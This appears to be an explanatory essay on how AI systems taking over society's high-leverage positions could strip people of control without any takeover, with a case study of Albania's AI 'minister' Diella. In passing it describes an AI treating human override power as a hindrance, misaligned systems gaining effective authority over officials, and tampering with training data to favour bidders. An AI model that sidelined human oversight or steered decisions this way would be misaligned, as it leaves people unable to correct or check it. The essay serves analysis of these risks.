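# AI systems in the positions that steer society, and the loss of human control

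## Leverage points, control and disempowerment

People could lose control of their societies to artificial intelligence (AI) even if no AI system seizes power. Some positions let their holders steer a society by deciding who gets what information, writing the rules, reorganising institutions or setting the goals that everyone else works towards. If AI systems come to do that work, people may keep their offices, votes and incomes but lose their say over where their society is going. This argument draws on systems thinking, the study of how the parts of a whole affect one another, and on recent writing about what "control" and "disempowerment" mean.

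### Meadows's places to intervene

A leverage point is a place in a system where a small change produces a large change in how the whole system behaves. The best-known list comes from Donella Meadows (1941–2001), an American environmental scientist who built computer models of economies and populations and was the lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Meadows published "Places to Intervene in a System" in 1997 and later expanded it. The full list ranks twelve leverage points from 12, the weakest, to 1, the strongest.

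| Rank | Place in the system |
|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers, such as taxes, subsidies and standards |
| 11 | The size of buffers, such as stocks and reserves |
| 10 | Physical structure, such as a road network |
| 9 | The length of delays |
| 8 | The strength of balancing feedback loops |
| 7 | The strength of reinforcing feedback loops |
| 6 | Information flows: who gets to know what |
| 5 | Rules: incentives, punishments and constraints |
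| 4 | The power to change the system's own structure |
| 3 | The system's goals |
| 2 | The mindset from which the system arises |
| 1 | The power to step outside any mindset |

Meadows illustrated information flows (6) with a Dutch housing development where some houses had the electricity meter in the basement and others had it in the front hall, where residents saw it every day. Everyone paid the same price, but the households with the meter in the hall used about a third less electricity.

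Rules (5) determine what people gain or lose by their actions. In a university, teachers grade students. If students graded teachers instead, the lectures and the hiring would soon change, even if the people and buildings stayed the same. Meadows advised looking at a system's rules, and at who has power over them, to understand why it goes wrong.

Meadows also used the term self-organisation for the power to change the system's own structure (4). For example, a village football club has this power if its members can vote to found a youth team or abolish the post of treasurer, whereas a franchise that must run exactly as head office prescribes does not.

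Goals (3) shape how all the leverage points below them work. A bus company whose only goal is punctuality will let its drivers skip stops to make up time, while one whose goal is to carry passengers will not, even if it has the same buses and timetable.

A high position is a role in which someone does one of these four kinds of work. That person could hand the work to an AI system. The top two entries are harder to hand over because they concern mindsets, which no one is assigned to manage as a job.

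In a feedback loop, the result of one action influences the next. A balancing loop (8) works against a change, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room. A reinforcing loop (7) amplifies a change, as when interest on savings earns further interest. Human review of an AI system's work is a balancing loop, and *Decoding the Black Box* (2025), which applies Meadows's ideas to AI, also classes periodic audits and outside reviews as balancing loops. By Meadows's ranking, then, a reviewer who corrects errors in a draft regulation has less leverage than the person or machine that writes it.

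Meadows based her ranking on judgement from decades of work on systems, rather than on data. She wrote the first version on a flip chart, on impulse, during a meeting about the new global trade regime, and admitted that it was "not exactly tightly reasoned". Murphy (2022), in *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?*, observes that she supported it with argument, her own experience and the reactions of colleagues. Thousands of later works cite her article, but Murphy found none that had formally tested the ranking. Murphy also doubts how well a list that grew out of models of stocks and flows suits social systems, and questions whether its order is right. The ranking gives a reason to expect that an AI system which sets goals matters more than one which adjusts a tax rate, but nobody has measured the difference.

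Murphy also points out that leverage depends on who is acting, which matters for AI. A policymaker can change a rule far more easily than a student activist can, so the same place in the system is more useful to the policymaker. Leverage points also contain leverage points of their own. When rules are written, for example, the choice of who produces the first draft may matter more than any later amendment.

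Meadows thought nearly all political attention goes to the numerical parameters at the bottom of her list of leverage points, which have little leverage. If she was right, a government could double its use of AI for letters and timetables with little effect on who steers the country, while a single AI system that drafts its regulations might have a large effect.

### What it means to be in control

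Most writing on AI "loss of control" is about operators no longer being able to restrain the AI itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) starts from what people want to do. The paper defines being in control as being able to set goals one can plausibly attain and then achieve them reliably, so a lottery winner does not control the lottery. The outcome must also be open. Nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it, since the sun comes up anyway.

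Chin and colleagues use "entity" for whoever sets a goal and "system" for whatever the entity uses to reach it. An entity can be a person, a company, a government or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians. If a householder wants the living room at 20°C, the householder is the entity, and the thermostat and heating are the system. An AI can also count as an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious.

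Control then has four requirements:

- **Setting and resetting goals.** Goals fail, or stop being worth having, and the entity must be able to replace them. A job applicant may, after enough rejections, decide to retire early instead.
- **A working control loop.** The system must sense its surroundings, decide what to do and intervene, over and over.
- **Enough capacity to respond.** The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby named this requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a powerful heater whose thermostat takes one reading a year.
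- **Aligned subsystems.** Where parts of the system have goals of their own, those goals must fit the larger one well enough. A delivery company does not steer its drivers' trucks. It sets routes, schedules and bonuses, and stays in control as long as drivers who follow their own interests also deliver the parcels on time.

When assessing capacity, Chin and colleagues count only what a system will do, not everything it can do. If somebody has set a strong heater never to run at full power, the unused power doesn't help in a blizzard. The same test applies to people, so a board that has the right to reject an AI system's proposals but in practice never would adds nothing to anyone's control.

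Capacity and alignment often conflict. A company driver with more discretion can find a way round a closed road, but can also more easily do something the company does not want. Organisations face the same trade-off when they give work to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through software tools. Looser instructions let the agents deal with more situations, but also give them more room to act in ways the organisation does not want.

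Chin and colleagues also put the definition in symbols. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of goal *g* if it has a system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. An entity can therefore be in control of one goal and not of another. For example, a country might reliably feed its people but have no comparable means of deciding how fast AI develops. The definition sets no threshold for "plausible" or "reliable". Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of both to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so two observers can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether control has been lost.

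Any claim about control has to specify who has it and at what level. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep. Likewise, a minister could lose control over a bill's wording but keep control over its purpose. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if AI-generated fake evidence swamps a court, the court may no longer be able to do its work, even though no AI system is running it.

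The four high positions match these requirements fairly well. Setting the goals meets the first requirement directly. Information flows determine what a control loop can sense. Rules are among the constraints and incentives that an entity uses to keep its parts aligned, and the power to reorganise lets it build new parts when the old ones are no longer adequate. The high positions are therefore worth watching regardless of Meadows's ranking, because a society whose members can no longer influence one of them lacks something that control requires.

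Some theorists would reject this vocabulary. Chin and colleagues discuss the view that outsiders can only perturb a social system, never command it, and the objection that humanity cannot lose control it never had. They answer the first by pointing out that the recommended alternatives, such as observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, come very close to control as they define it. That answer seems right, and it also helps with the second objection. No one has ever fully controlled a whole society, but people could still lose the partial influence they have had.

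### Disempowerment

Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to influence the outcomes that matter to them, whether or not anyone takes that ability by force. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect this loss to follow as AI replaces human labour and thought. They describe disempowered people as unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, and trace both through the economy, culture and the state.

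In relative disempowerment, people may live well. They keep their wealth, or even add to it through shares or state payments, but have less and less say in what the economy does. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural side of this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and media are in some ways livelier than ever but who are marginal in the states around them. In politics, elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

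Absolute disempowerment affects people's basic needs and freedoms. AI-driven businesses could outbid people for land and energy, making necessities unaffordable even in a rich economy. Citizens could be subject to laws they cannot understand without AI help, and the state could treat human decisions as a security risk.

The relative form is much harder to notice. Kulveit and colleagues warn that growth and apparent prosperity could hide it, and the usual signs of political health, such as regular elections, would still be present.

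Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, sorts disempowerment by the kind of power at stake. The paper is about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, but its categories are useful without that assumption:

- **Domination** is illegitimate power over people. The word "illegitimate" matters. A basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where has power over the players, but they consent to it and it serves their interests, so the coach does not dominate them.
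- **Incapacitation** is the loss of people's capacity to build a good daily life, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning in it.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment as largely disenfranchisement without incapacitation, while absolute disempowerment involves both. High positions are most directly connected to disenfranchisement, because the decisions that shape a civilisation are largely about its rules, institutions and goals.

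Bales also points out that AI systems can gain some kinds of power without people losing any. If power means domination, a gain for AI systems does imply a loss for people, because domination requires someone to dominate. But if power means the ability to get things done, both can gain, just as a researcher who cures cancer makes both herself and the patients more powerful. An AI system's high position therefore doesn't establish that people have been disempowered, which requires separate evidence that they have lost influence. Bales also leaves open whether every such loss would be bad, since a cruel dictator losing control of a country is different from a democracy losing it.

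Whether people can reverse the arrangement also matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the objectives, the rules and the authority they have handed over. It counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. On this view, a formal right to take back control would not count for much if no one still knew how to do the work.

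Within a single decision, one party can also hold the right to decide while another has the actual influence. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide. Effective authority, which Aghion and Tirole call real authority in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, is actual influence over the decision, whoever holds the right. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) notes that an AI system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority while the managers keep the formal sign-off.

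## The argument that control passes with the high positions

The argument that people lose control of a society when AI systems fill its high positions has five steps. No one seems to have published all of it in Meadows's terms, so this version combines parts from several writers.

1. **A few positions shape everything below them.** This is Meadows's view. Chin and colleagues lend it some support by arranging goals in a hierarchy, where lower goals serve higher ones.
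2. **Speed, cost and competition push institutions to give these positions to AI.** Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers at every level to come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist to lose out eventually to those who don't.
3. **Whoever fills a high position has effective authority, even if people keep the formal right to decide.** This extends Aghion and Tirole's work on organisations. As *Behavioural feasible set* summarises it, real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative.
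4. **People then lose the skill and standing to take the positions back.** Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, builds a mathematical model of this step.
5. **People can therefore lose control without any AI system rebelling or seizing power.** Both Kulveit and colleagues and Sahoo reach this conclusion.

Sahoo comes closest to making the whole argument, but does not cite Meadows or single out particular positions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that each step in a chain like this needs its own evidence, and some of these steps have much more of it than others.

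The pressure to delegate is easiest to see in business. If one trading firm's managers take a day over each decision and a rival's AI takes a second, the slower firm will lose trades until it changes or closes. A parliament feels the pressure less directly, through tight budgets, rival states and lobbying, because it can't go bankrupt if its lawyers draft slowly. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that gain from replacing people to spend part of their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion, which would make further replacement easier. That is plausible, but such influence is a weaker pressure than the threat of closure.

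People may lose control even without competition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's power to override an AI system as a hindrance to that system, whatever its goal. On this reasoning, even a system with no rivals and a correctly specified goal of human welfare could best achieve that goal by leaving people with formal authority that has no force. This is a theoretical result about an idealised agent.

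The claim about effective authority draws on economic theory about how someone with information can steer someone without it. *Behavioural feasible set* describes how the informed person can reveal facts selectively to nudge the other towards a choice, or design what the other sees so that they never reach some conclusions. For example, a minister who receives three draft bills, all of which keep a fuel subsidy, can choose freely among them and never consider abolishing it. Power over which options reach the decision-maker is called agenda control.

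Human officials have always had agenda control over ministers, but when they used it, authority stayed with people. A minister can also regain that authority by asking for a bill that wasn't offered. An AI system that drafts the bills therefore has effective authority only to the extent that ministers have stopped asking for other bills or can no longer tell what to ask for.

### Holding the positions and being needed

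Kulveit and colleagues explain the loss of control differently. In their account, economies, states and cultures have served people because they needed people to function. Governments, for example, needed people's labour, the taxes on it and enough of their consent to govern. Once AI does the work, they all have less reason to serve people. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens.

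The two accounts often lead to the same conclusion, since the same AI systems could replace workers and fill high positions. Their conclusions differ when only one of these has happened.

| | People hold the high positions | AI systems hold the high positions |
|---|---|---|
| **Institutions still need people** | Both accounts: people keep control | Positions account: people lose control. Dependence account: institutions still have reason to serve them |
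| **Institutions no longer need people** | Positions account: people keep control. Dependence account: they are likely to lose it | Both accounts: people lose control |

Suppose people still write the laws and set the goals, but AI does all the productive work. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the dependence account, offered a historical parallel to this situation in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet an enormous new source of wealth grew largely outside their control. Kings went from being absolute rulers to being figureheads.

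The kings are a poor test of the two accounts because they lost their high positions when Parliament took over lawmaking. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and the revolution of 1688 drove out James II. The aristocracy is a better test. The House of Lords could block most bills outright until 1911, long after industry had overtaken land as a source of wealth. The aristocracy's high position preserved some of its power for generations, but not permanently. This suggests that people who still held the high positions but whom nobody needed would keep control for a time, and would then have to defend it against whoever produced the wealth.

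Now suppose the reverse, a country where most adults still have jobs and pay taxes, but AI systems rank the news, draft the laws, reorganise the ministries and set their targets. On the positions account, people there have already lost control, while on the dependence account, the state must still keep them healthy, trained and reasonably content, and they can threaten to stop work. Unions in the creative industries have used strikes to demand rules on AI. But being needed guarantees people only some upkeep and bargaining power, not a say in the law, since landowners needed serfs for centuries without giving them one.

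The two kinds of loss could also come at different times. Few people work in high positions, so AI systems could take over that work while employment stayed high. Someone who watched only jobs and tax revenue would miss the change.

### Losing the ability to take the positions back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that to take a position back from an AI system, people need decision rights that still work, a replacement for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Sahoo tries to show how people could lose all three while elections and budget votes go on as before.

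The process starts when AI systems that choose information to keep people engaged make sudden, emotional events seem more urgent than slow dangers. Governments respond to the crises that people can see. Human deliberation starts to look like a harmful delay, so governments delegate more decisions to AI systems. Experts who might have foreseen slower problems move to crisis teams or leave, and eventually nobody knows enough to challenge what the AI systems recommend.

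Sahoo models this with a quantity *C*, an institution's capacity to contest and change AI recommendations. In slightly simplified notation, the capacity changes each year as follows:

*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − *δD* − *αu*)

Here *D* is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and *δ* is the yearly loss of capacity when that share is 100%. The variable *u* is 1 in a year when the institution doesn't use its own skill and 0 otherwise, and *α* is the yearly loss from disuse. Sahoo sets *δ* at 8% and *α* at 9%. An institution that delegates half its decisions but keeps using its skill loses 4% of its capacity a year and has about two-thirds left after ten years. One that delegates everything and stops using its skill loses 17% a year and has about 16% left after ten years. In the model, delegation also rises as capacity falls, so the loss speeds up.

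Sahoo argues that below some level of *C*, rebuilding costs more than an institution would rationally pay. The simulation reaches that point in 15 to 20 years. Formal procedures for challenging AI decisions, together with rules that direct attention to high-impact problems, delay this to about year 25, and protected budgets for long-term work delay it to about year 38. Capacity recovers only under a complete redesign, which also reserves some major decisions for human deliberation and limits how far trouble in one part of society can spread to others.

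The 8% and 9% are assumptions, not measurements from a government that had handed decisions to AI. Sahoo chose the first after looking at research on outsourcing, British prison privatisation, Pentagon contractors and people who correct an AI's decisions. The second comes from research on fading skills and organisational memory. Some of these sources fit badly. For example, the paper cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* as support for a monthly decline in complex skills.

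The timing depends heavily on the rates chosen. The point of no return comes after 40 to 50 years with rates of 3% and 2%, and after 8 to 12 years with 15% for both. Every version ends in the same place because nothing in the equation can raise *C*, whether by recruitment, training or renewed practice. Any institution that keeps delegating must therefore decline. Sahoo takes the shared outcome as a sign that the result is robust, but the equation guarantees it. The model assumes that nobody rebuilds capacity and shows how fast it would then fall.

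The paper's historical test does not settle this either. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention and long-term work fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and never recovered after the financial crisis. Spending is a rough measure of skill, and the fall began long before governments had AI systems to delegate such decisions to. Sahoo also describes the fall as one from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which cannot be right because total federal spending is trillions of dollars.

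It is plausible that officials who stop doing a job get worse at it. How quickly this happens is unknown, and so is the cost of training replacements.

People could also lose the standing to object to AI decisions while they still have the skill to do so. Sahoo points out that a decision by an AI system with a stated objective can seem more legitimate than an official's personal judgement, especially where the subject is too complex for anyone to check. An official complaints channel could strengthen that impression if people see that it exists but don't notice how rarely complaints succeed. The paper proposes a fall in the number of human challenges to AI recommendations as one warning sign, but people would also object less if the recommendations got better.

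### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, losing influence leads to further losses, and little counteracts them. Jedlička finds this hard to reconcile with history. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike, struck over working conditions and tried to spoil training data. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

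Jedlička also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and different relations between state and business, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds. Some societies may hand over much more control than others, and some may take it back.

This criticism also applies to Sahoo's equation, in which capacity never rises. Kulveit and colleagues, as Jedlička reads them, assume that AI-enhanced security forces would hold off a revolution. That assumption applies only to a late stage, when the state no longer depends on human soldiers and police, so it doesn't explain why people would fail to act earlier.

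A better reply is that AI systems can take over high positions without giving people much to resist. The machine-breakers knew which machines threatened their work. When an AI system starts to draft regulations, few people lose their jobs, and there may be no particular day when anything seems to change. Even the open revolts that Jedlička describes often had only a brief direct effect.

Some people do notice, however. A proposed ban on AI-written laws in California is an attempt to keep AI out of a high position. If such a campaign succeeds, people keep the job of writing laws. Jedlička's objection therefore refutes any claim that the loss of control is inevitable. The argument's conclusion is only that people can lose control in this way, at least in some places.

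*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the dependence account, points out that a slow process leaves people time to study the problem and respond, perhaps with help from AI. This is a good reason for optimism if people keep their skills in the meantime, but if their skills fade as Sahoo expects, responding gets harder the longer they wait.

### Whether the owners gain the power instead

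According to the same notes, most people could lose influence, but probably not everyone would. AI systems have owners. If the systems earn no wages, all income goes to people who own capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. A few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps a few dozen people control the organisations that matter. If these people have aligned AI systems, which reliably do what they want, they can ask the systems for a truthful warning before losing control. The group is also small enough to coordinate, and its members deal with one another repeatedly.

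*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a rough guess that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, took a similar view of the danger in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, saying that gradual changes, as well as AI-enabled coups, could leave a small elite in de facto control.

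Most people would lose their say in either case, so the objection does little to reassure them, but it does affect who gains control. An owner who decides what an AI system is for, and would actually change that purpose if it went wrong, still holds the goals position, and the AI system exercises power on the owner's behalf.

Owners might not keep that position, though. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name. Medieval kings had a real say over customs duties and could spend the proceeds, but today's king has little say in either. Chief executives, too, often serve their companies more than their companies serve them. If an institution's AI systems pursue its growth or survival, they may be loyal to the institution rather than to its nominal head.

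Property may not protect people either. Millidge's essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025) argues against the idea that everyone could live off investments. People would have to choose the right ones while AI transforms the economy, and their ownership would depend on a state that continues to enforce it. A co-author of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues expects rights for AI systems to matter most. If AI systems could own property, income from it would no longer have to go to people.

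*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to make the best case for the view it questions. Its scenario has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI products. People who hand more decisions to somewhat misaligned AI gain an advantage over their neighbours, while humanity's total share of control shrinks. These people come to prefer AI systems that play down the danger, and adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. The cautious minority has to use the same systems to keep up.

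That scenario needs many competitors and AI systems that are misaligned, but not so badly that people stop using them. With a few dominant companies and well-aligned systems, the owners seem more likely to keep control than to lose it.

### Losing power and living better

In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025, Matthew Barnett argued that a group can lose relative power without becoming worse off. The Industrial Revolution reduced the influence of the aristocracy, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people became better off. People could likewise trade with AI systems whose goals differ from their own and live off property, as many retirees do. Barnett added that AI systems may deserve moral consideration, in which case their growing influence would not be bad in itself from an impartial point of view.

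In the same discussion, Ian Turner asked what people would have to sell once machines did almost everything better. Turner also suspected that AI systems would manage capital better and eventually own all of it. Barnett answered that any individual is already weak compared with everyone else combined, yet most people live without fear because legal institutions protect them. Turner replied that chimpanzees could not have set up a legal system to keep humans out of their habitat.

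The best reply to Barnett is that the safeguard Barnett relies on, legal protection, depends on who makes the rules, and making the rules is one of the high positions. The aristocrats who remained comfortable lived under laws that people made and enforced, and for a long time many aristocrats sat in the legislature. If AI systems write and interpret the law, human property is only as secure as those systems make it. People without wages are also more exposed if that protection fails. A retiree who loses their pension may have no other means of support, while a worker who loses their savings can earn more.

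Barnett could still be right about living standards, perhaps for a very long time. People would then be well off but unable to ensure they stayed that way. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much they value having a say and what they think they owe to AI systems, questions that the argument about high positions does not settle.

### Whether AI would manage society better

Some critics would welcome the handover. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that aligned AI could be better in every respect. It compares insisting that humans decide to letting a ten-year-old make major decisions. AI systems might coordinate traffic, medicine and trade in ways no ministry could, and everyone might benefit.

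This objection has some support in Chin and colleagues' definition of control, which depends partly on achieving one's goals. If AI systems can handle problems that a society couldn't handle before, the society can achieve more of its goals. By that measure, delegating to them could increase its control.

The definition also requires that people can change their goals, and delegation to a more capable system could still fail this requirement. Sahoo argues that nobody can specify everything people want. An AI system that allocates resources according to the values of 2026 may leave out something that people in 2050 consider essential. If the system is too entrenched to modify, its competence makes matters worse, because it pursues the old goals more effectively.

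Greater capability also doesn't settle whose wishes an AI system should follow. A government's AI systems could serve the government as an institution, but its leaders might then end up approving proposals without a check that could lead to rejection. The systems could serve the president or prime minister personally, which would concentrate power in one person. To manage society for everyone, they would need a method for settling conflicts between people who want different things, and someone would have to choose that method.

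*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* accepts that people could plan for a future they do not control and try to make it a good one, but considers this very hard, especially if they lose control by accident. A cautious government could give an AI system a high position for a fixed term, keep enough people in practice to do the work themselves, and take the position back at the end unless the legislature voted to renew. That would take money and time, which competition pushes institutions to save.

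## Albania's AI minister: a title and the power behind it

On 11 September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented a new cabinet that included an AI system called Diella, the Albanian word for "sun". The government had launched Diella that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, its public services website. Its new job was public procurement, the state's purchase of goods and services from private companies. According to The Express Tribune's *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025), it would manage and award all public tenders, in which companies compete for these contracts. Whoever writes the terms of a tender sets the rules for every bidder, so the announced job included a high position, but Diella has received much less power than that.

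### The decree

President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama as prime minister on 12 September. Article 2 of that decree also made Rama responsible for Diella's "establishment and functioning", as Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* quotes it. When Begaj then appointed 16 ministers, Diella was not among them. English versions of Article 2 differ over whether it concerns a virtual minister, as in the Manila Bulletin (2025), or a virtual ministry, as in the notice that the Albanian Government published when the cabinet took office. All of them make Rama responsible. The president's office described this as "a specific function" of the prime minister, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*

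Albania's constitution seems to bar an AI from actually serving as a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Article 100 requires every cabinet member to be a natural person who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that the constitution gives no basis for an AI minister, and that Albanian law does not define who is legally accountable for an AI system's actions. Rama therefore answers for Diella as a whole, but if a particular tender is faulty, it is unclear whether Rama, the official who signed it or the agency that runs the software would be liable.

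The government's web page on Diella still calls the system Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. On 18 September, Rama showed parliament a video speech by the avatar, a woman in traditional dress. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They also boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, as Fortune (2025) reported. By October the opposition was challenging the appointment in court.

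### What the system does

Diella's known work is as a chatbot on the e-Albania site. According to the Albanian Government, by September 2025 it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents issued through the site carried its digital seal. Helping people obtain certificates gives a chatbot little influence over the country.

The plan for tenders is more important. Pillay (2025), in *The World's First AI-Powered Minister Tests the Future of Government*, lists four steps that Diella would perform, with a human procurement expert signing off on its recommendation at each one. Choosing the winner is not among them, but any of the four could affect who wins. Suppose a health ministry wants to buy ambulances:

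| Planned step | How it could affect the result |
|---|---|
| Drafting the terms of reference, which describe what the state wants | Only one manufacturer's vehicle fits the description |
| Specifying who may bid | A demand for ten years' experience excludes newer companies |
| Setting the maximum price | A low limit drives away all but the cheapest suppliers |
| Checking the bidders' documents | A rejected certificate removes a bidder |

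The first three steps therefore give agenda control to whoever performs them, even if a person always picks the winner.

The government had not yet used Diella for tenders in October 2025, and apparently still had not in August 2026. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that Rama expected Diella to eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, but that the government had not fully explained how. Rama has continued to promote the system abroad. In September 2026, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

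### The agency behind it

Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with Microsoft by fine-tuning one of OpenAI's GPT models, which means training it further for a particular use. AKSHI also oversees Diella, along with the state's databases and much of its other digital infrastructure. The agency is under the prime minister's authority, as the Tirana Times notes, so Rama is both legally responsible for Diella and in charge of the agency that runs it.

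Outsiders can see little of how Diella works. AKSHI's director of AI, Enio Kaso, told Pillay that the agency logs and monitors everything, but the government has not explained how citizens could examine Diella's reasoning about a tender. DW reported in October 2025 that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision.

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors moved against an alleged criminal network at the top of AKSHI. A court ordered measures against eight people and put the agency's director general and her deputy under house arrest (Tirana Times, 2025). Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. By August 2026 the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, cash and bank accounts, but had not indicted any of the accused.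 The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

The former director was still under investigation in November 2026. By then, Albania's High Court had replaced her house arrest with a ban on leaving the country and a requirement to report to police twice a month, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026).

In a separate lawsuit over the avatar, the actor Anila Bisha is seeking €1 million in damages from defendants including Rama and AKSHI. She signed a contract in December 2024 that, according to her court filing, let the government use her face and voice for the e-Albania chatbot for one year. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that she learned of the ministerial role from the live presentation of the cabinet. She has asked the court to suspend the use of her likeness until it rules. The government says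 her claim has no basis.

The corruption case bears more directly on who would have power if Diella did work on tenders. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Kayser-Bril argues that someone could change the code or tamper with the training data to favour certain bidders without leaving a trace. No one has shown that this has happened. If it did, the AI system would make the recommendations, but the person who tampered with it would have the power.

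### Aghion and Tirole's model

Diella has a title but apparently no influence over tenders. A system can also have a great deal of influence without a title. Aghion and Tirole's 1997 model of formal and real authority shows how this can happen, although it describes bosses and subordinates, not AI.

In the model, a principal has the right to decide and an agent can make proposals. Let the principal be the official who must approve the terms for buying ambulances, and the agent an AI system that drafts them. Many versions are possible, and some would be disastrous, but nobody can tell them apart without studying them. The official learns which version is best with probability *E*, and the AI system learns which one best fits its own objective with probability *e*. There are three possible results:

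- **The official knows.** The official chooses the best version, whatever the AI system proposes. This happens with probability *E*.
- **Only the AI system knows.** The official accepts its proposal, so in effect the AI system decides. This happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.
- **Neither knows.** The official keeps the existing arrangement, because a blind choice could be disastrous. This happens with probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*).

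Now compare a well-informed official who has a mediocre AI system with a poorly informed official who has a very good one.

| | *E* = 0.6, *e* = 0.5 | *E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The official decides | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| The AI system in effect decides | 0.20 | 0.855 |
| Nothing changes | 0.20 | 0.045 |

The AI system's share of decisions rises from one in five to more than five in six. The official has the same right to say no in both cases, and a law or an organisation chart would show no difference.

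Most of that rise depends on the official knowing less. The AI system's share rises from 0.20 to 0.38 if only the AI system improves, from 0.5 to 0.95, but to 0.45 if only the official's knowledge falls, from 0.6 to 0.1. The AI system's share cannot exceed 1 − *E*, so an official who knows the best option 60% of the time keeps at least 60% of the decisions, however good the AI system becomes.

Unfortunately, a better AI system also gives the official less reason to learn. Suppose the best version is worth *B* to the official, the AI system has something to propose with probability *e*, and the version it prefers is worth *αB* to the official on average. An official who knows the best version gets *B*, and one who doesn't gets *αeB* on average, so learning is worth (1 − *αe*)*B*. If *α* is 0.8, this falls from 0.6*B* to 0.24*B* as *e* rises from 0.5 to 0.95. A busy official would sensibly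 spend less time on the subject, even if their skill did not fade as Sahoo describes.

Aghion and Tirole also found that a boss who knows less can be an advantage, because subordinates work harder on proposals they expect the boss to accept. A company may therefore gain from managers who are too busy to overrule everyone. An AI system doesn't need this encouragement, so an official who checks its work more closely loses time but does not discourage it from preparing the next proposal.

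### What the model assumes

The official accepts a proposal without understanding it only if the official's interests and the AI system's overlap enough. In the model, this means that *α* is above zero, so the AI system's preferred version is better for the official, on average, than changing nothing. If the official expected the AI system's proposals to do more harm than good, it would be sensible to reject them all, and the AI system would have no effective authority.

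This applies even if an AI system has no interests in the human sense. It depends on the objective that the system's proposals serve, which could come from its training, its instructions or someone who has tampered with it. An official who wrongly believes that this objective is harmless will keep accepting its proposals. The formula gives the chance that a proposal settles the matter but does not identify whose purposes the proposal serves.

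The model also treats knowledge as all or nothing and assumes that the official and the AI system learn separately. Real officials often know part of what they need, and may have learned it from the AI system's summary. An official who has read only that summary might feel well informed but be unable to notice what it left out. If the formula counted that official as informed, it would understate the AI system's influence.

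A large share for the AI system isn't necessarily harmful either, because if *α* is 1, the official gets the full value of the best version whenever the AI system finds it. The danger is that the official no longer knows the subject and might not notice if *α* later fell.

### Titles as evidence of power

Diella has so far made no proposals on tenders, so none could be accepted and its *e* for them has been effectively zero. Its effective authority over tenders is therefore also zero, regardless of its title or what the officials know.

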